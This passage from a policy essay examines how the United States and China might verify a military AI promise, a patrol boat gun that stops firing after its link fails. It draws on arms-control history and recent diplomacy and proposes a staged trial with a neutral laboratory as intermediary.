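Sceptics of an intermediary can point out that Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles directly for decades. Under the INF treaty of 1987, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START later allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and they never resumed. At missile bases, inspectors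 counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' exact shape.

Each government knew its own inspectors were loyal to it, and if the other side obstructed them, it could immediately obstruct the other side's inspectors in return. An intermediary offers neither that assurance of loyalty nor that way to retaliate.

But the missile inspectors were mostly counting, and both governments were willing to reveal the totals. To judge ship-recognition software, a rival's engineers would have to see which ships it misidentifies and in what weather. Testing the patrol boat's timer is closer to the missile inspections, since a rival officer could stand on the pier, choose when to cut the link and time the last shot. The record of direct inspection is therefore a good argument against an intermediary when a test reveals little, but a much weaker one when the results themselves are secret.

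The best example for supporters of an intermediary is the destruction of chemical weapons. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons and inspect each other's work, but it never took effect. Instead, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of about 40,000 tonnes in Russia, which finished in 2017, and nearly 28,000 tonnes in the United States, which finished in 2023. Both countries let an international body work at their military sites for years. However, they were getting rid of weapons they no longer wanted, so the inspectors learned little that an enemy could use.

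Egypt and Israel accepted a third-party monitor two years after fighting a war. Under their 1975 agreement, American civilians ran sensors near two mountain passes in the Sinai and reported movements to both sides. The United States was not neutral, since it was Israel's main arms supplier, but both governments wanted its help and had reason to keep it satisfied. No outside state has that kind of influence over the United States or China.

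The intermediary's nationality would also matter to China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong objects that the standards for judging Anthropic's Mythos model come mainly from American institutions.

Rivals might also verify each other directly with computers that keep each side's data private, as Lawfare suggests, but they would still need people to approve the tests and settle disputes.

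### Relying on disclosure and intelligence

States have sometimes made large changes to their forces without any inspection. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Both countries removed thousands of weapons from service. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, but had no right to inspect.

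The patrol boat's owner could similarly announce the ten-second promise, publish the test method and cut a boat's link in front of a rival ship. This would cost little and involve no outsider, but the owner would choose the boat, the day and the weather. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting by AI developers doesn't replace external verification, and the same applies to a navy.

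The rival's intelligence could help, but mainly by disproving the promise. A single recording of a gun firing 20 seconds after a link loss would show a breach, but confirming the promise takes far more observations. If the rival recorded 20 real link losses and the gun stopped in time after every one, it could be only 95 per cent confident, by the formula used for the trials, that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent. Collecting even 20 would take years, because a boat seldom loses its link while firing.

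Another objection applies to all formal verification of AI. NIPP, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, energy and talent. This is a serious problem for a treaty limiting AI as a whole. It matters less for the patrol boat, because a promise about when one gun stops firing doesn't require counting or capping AI.

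### How better verification can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

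Science couldn't settle the dispute, because a seismologist could calculate the chance of catching a secret test but couldn't tell either government what chance was enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose that seismometers left 50 tremors a year unexplained and that one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance.

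Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that AI makes this old problem worse. Better analysis helps a monitor detect cheating, but it also lets the monitor infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state responds by restricting the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make a deal harder to reach. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might infer from data that its rival stores today.

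Daley applies this argument to an imagined deal in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. The reasoning is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure how strong the cycle is. It should be weaker in the patrol boat case, because the rival would receive one verdict per software version instead of continuous data. The political part would still apply, for instance if the owner offered 299 trials and the rival insisted on 2,995.

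To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A jointly governed secretariat would receive the records, and a jointly trusted panel could secretly study methods of cheating and publish its conclusions. These bodies would belong to the two rivals, so they would not be neutral third parties. Argentina and Brazil have run a similar joint nuclear agency since 1991, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. However, the two were already ending their nuclear rivalry when they created it.

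Daley also warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A state has little reason to give up secrecy if it expects a lasting lead from it. This is less of a problem for the boat than for advanced AI research, since neither navy gains a lasting advantage from a gun that keeps firing after its radio fails.

### Where US–China diplomacy stands

New START expired in February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the arms control system that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair, partly because domestic politics punish compromise. Also in February 2026, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Yang reports in *Machine warfare is coming*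 that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers a global convention unlikely in the short term.

In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

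Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that official teams discussed AI again in September, alongside trade. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

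On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

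Bessent's statement contains two standards. If the patrol boat's software fired at one attacker without human approval, it would break the first, but it might not break the second, because a few shots are hardly a major military action. The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. China's defence ministry had taken a broader position in March, saying that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

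Neither government has explained how the November understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of the measures announced so far gives a third party a role.

The planned exchange on testing is the closest thing to a starting point, although it concerns advanced models before release, not weapons. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* suggested a separate official dialogue on military uses. A trial with patrol boats would need a dialogue of that kind, because defence ministries would have to supply the engineers.

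### What experts propose

In September, American and Chinese security experts from an unofficial dialogue proposed safeguards for military AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because each country could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different level of autonomy. These proposals are for arrangements between two governments, with no outside body to check them.

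The lack of shared definitions is a practical problem. Experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019. They found that they needed a glossary from each side to understand each other, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Two navies would have to go further and write a single definition of a lost link.

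Other proposals also rely on direct talks. In May, CNAS (2026) recommended that experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that the two countries extend their AI talks to conventional weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical best practices to anything like an arms control agreement. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, partly because an official meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024.

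Rivals could cooperate more easily on some safety topics than on others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. This supports a joint trial of test equipment, but not the exchange of results from current weapons. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that rivals share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, and use unofficial talks for the less sensitive subjects.

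The most detailed proposal on verification, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), came on 24 November from the Safe AI Forum, which brings together Chinese and Western AI experts. It discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into claims that someone can check, and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

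An intermediary would fit best into oversight, as an inspector or auditor. Mathematical proofs would reduce the need for one, while shared infrastructure, such as a neutral data centre, would need someone to host and guard it. The paper's abstract does not assign any of these jobs to a third party, and it covers advanced AI in general, not weapons. It calls for research on verification that both sides can trust, and says that some methods are more mature than others.

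Of these 2026 proposals, Daley's secretariat and panel come closest to an intermediary. Given the lack of official interest, the United States and China are unlikely to let an outsider examine a weapon in service any time soon. A trial that exposed no weapon secrets would require much less of them.

### A staged start

The United States and the Soviet Union once used a joint experiment to resolve a dispute over verification. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, set up seismometers near the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which helped lead to the joint experiment. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear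 explosion at its test site. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules and the treaty took effect.

Daley gives a slower example, an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley recommends short cycles of joint testing before governments commit to treaty positions. These cycles might begin as unofficial exercises.

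The two navies could begin by testing a boat that contains nothing secret, then test a retired weapon, and only then test one claim about a boat in service. They could use the results of each stage to judge whether the next was worth the risk.

#### An unclassified boat

The navies would buy commercial uncrewed boats, fit them with water cannon and build simple timers to cut the pumps when the radio link fails. A laboratory in a neutral state would act as intermediary. Each navy's engineers would supply timers, some sound and some with hidden faults, and the laboratory would have to tell them apart. It would have to catch all of 59 faulty timers to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults. This result would apply only to the kinds of fault the engineers had thought of.

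The trial could also measure leaks. Each timer would have a secret setting with ten possible values, standing in for a military secret. After each verdict, experts from the other navy would try to guess the setting, using anything they had learned from the certificate or the laboratory's staff. In 20 rounds they should get about two right by luck. The chance of five or more correct guesses would be about 4 per cent, so a score that high would suggest a leak. This would be a small test of what Daley calls filterability, and the navies would probably not use their best spies for it.

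#### A retired weapon

Each navy would then submit a weapon it had withdrawn from service, with its original software and test records. Before the examination, it would give the rival a hash of the complete file. After the intermediary issued its verdict, the owner would disclose the file to the rival, which would check whether the evidence supported the verdict. The owner could disclose the file only because the weapon was retired. For a weapon in service, the rival would have to trust the intermediary without seeing the file.

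The hash would not reveal changes the owner had made earlier, but the rival could compare the records with what its own ships had observed while the weapon was in service.

Retired software can reveal more than an old chemical shell, because programmers often reuse code. The owner's security service would need to compare the old program with current ones before submitting it, and might have to choose a different weapon.

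At this stage each government should also privately write down which orders it would change if a boat in service passed. If neither would change any, the certificate wouldn't be worth the secrets it put at risk.

#### One claim about a boat in service

The last stage would test the ten-second promise, but only for peacetime patrols and one class of boat from each navy. Both navies would submit their boats at the same time, so neither had to expose itself first. The intermediary would run the trials, check that randomly chosen boats carried the tested version of the software, and issue a certificate valid for six months. If both classes passed, and the test was strong enough to justify the risk, each navy could order its captains to wait ten seconds before returning fire at a boat that had lost its link.

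The table gives conditions for continuing or stopping. The costs in money are rough estimates.

| | Unclassified boat | Retired weapon | Boat in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost borne | About $12 million, if 40 people work for a year at $250,000 each and equipment costs $2 million | Perhaps twice as much, mainly for security reviews | Weeks of boat time, and a timer the navy can't freely update |
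| Information exposed | How each side's engineers test equipment and hide faults | The old design, and any parts of it that newer weapons still use | To the rival, that jamming stops the gun; to the intermediary, how the timer and receiver work |
| Result that justifies going on | The laboratory catches all 59 faulty timers and passes nearly all the sound ones, and guesses of the secret settings are no better than luck | The opened files support the verdicts, and both governments would change their orders after a pass | Both classes pass, the software matches and captains receive new orders; the navies could then renew the certificate or add a claim |
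| Sign that it should stop | Settings still leak after one round of repairs, or the navies can't agree on which timers are faulty | A government refuses to open its file, or a file contradicts the verdict | An inspector finds substituted software, either side uses the inspections to spy, or one keeps demanding access unrelated to the timer |

If the trial ended after the first stage, the navies would lose some money and a year of engineers' time, but no weapon secrets. Stopping after the third stage would be more dangerous, because captains might still be following orders that relied on the certificate. The agreement should therefore require each navy to notify the other before withdrawing, except after a breach, so that both can change their orders first.

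The navies would also need deadlines, because a change of government could end political support for the trial, as it did for the Trilateral Initiative. If the first two stages took at most a year each, a US–China trial that began in January 2027 could reach the third stage just before the next American president takes office in January 2029.
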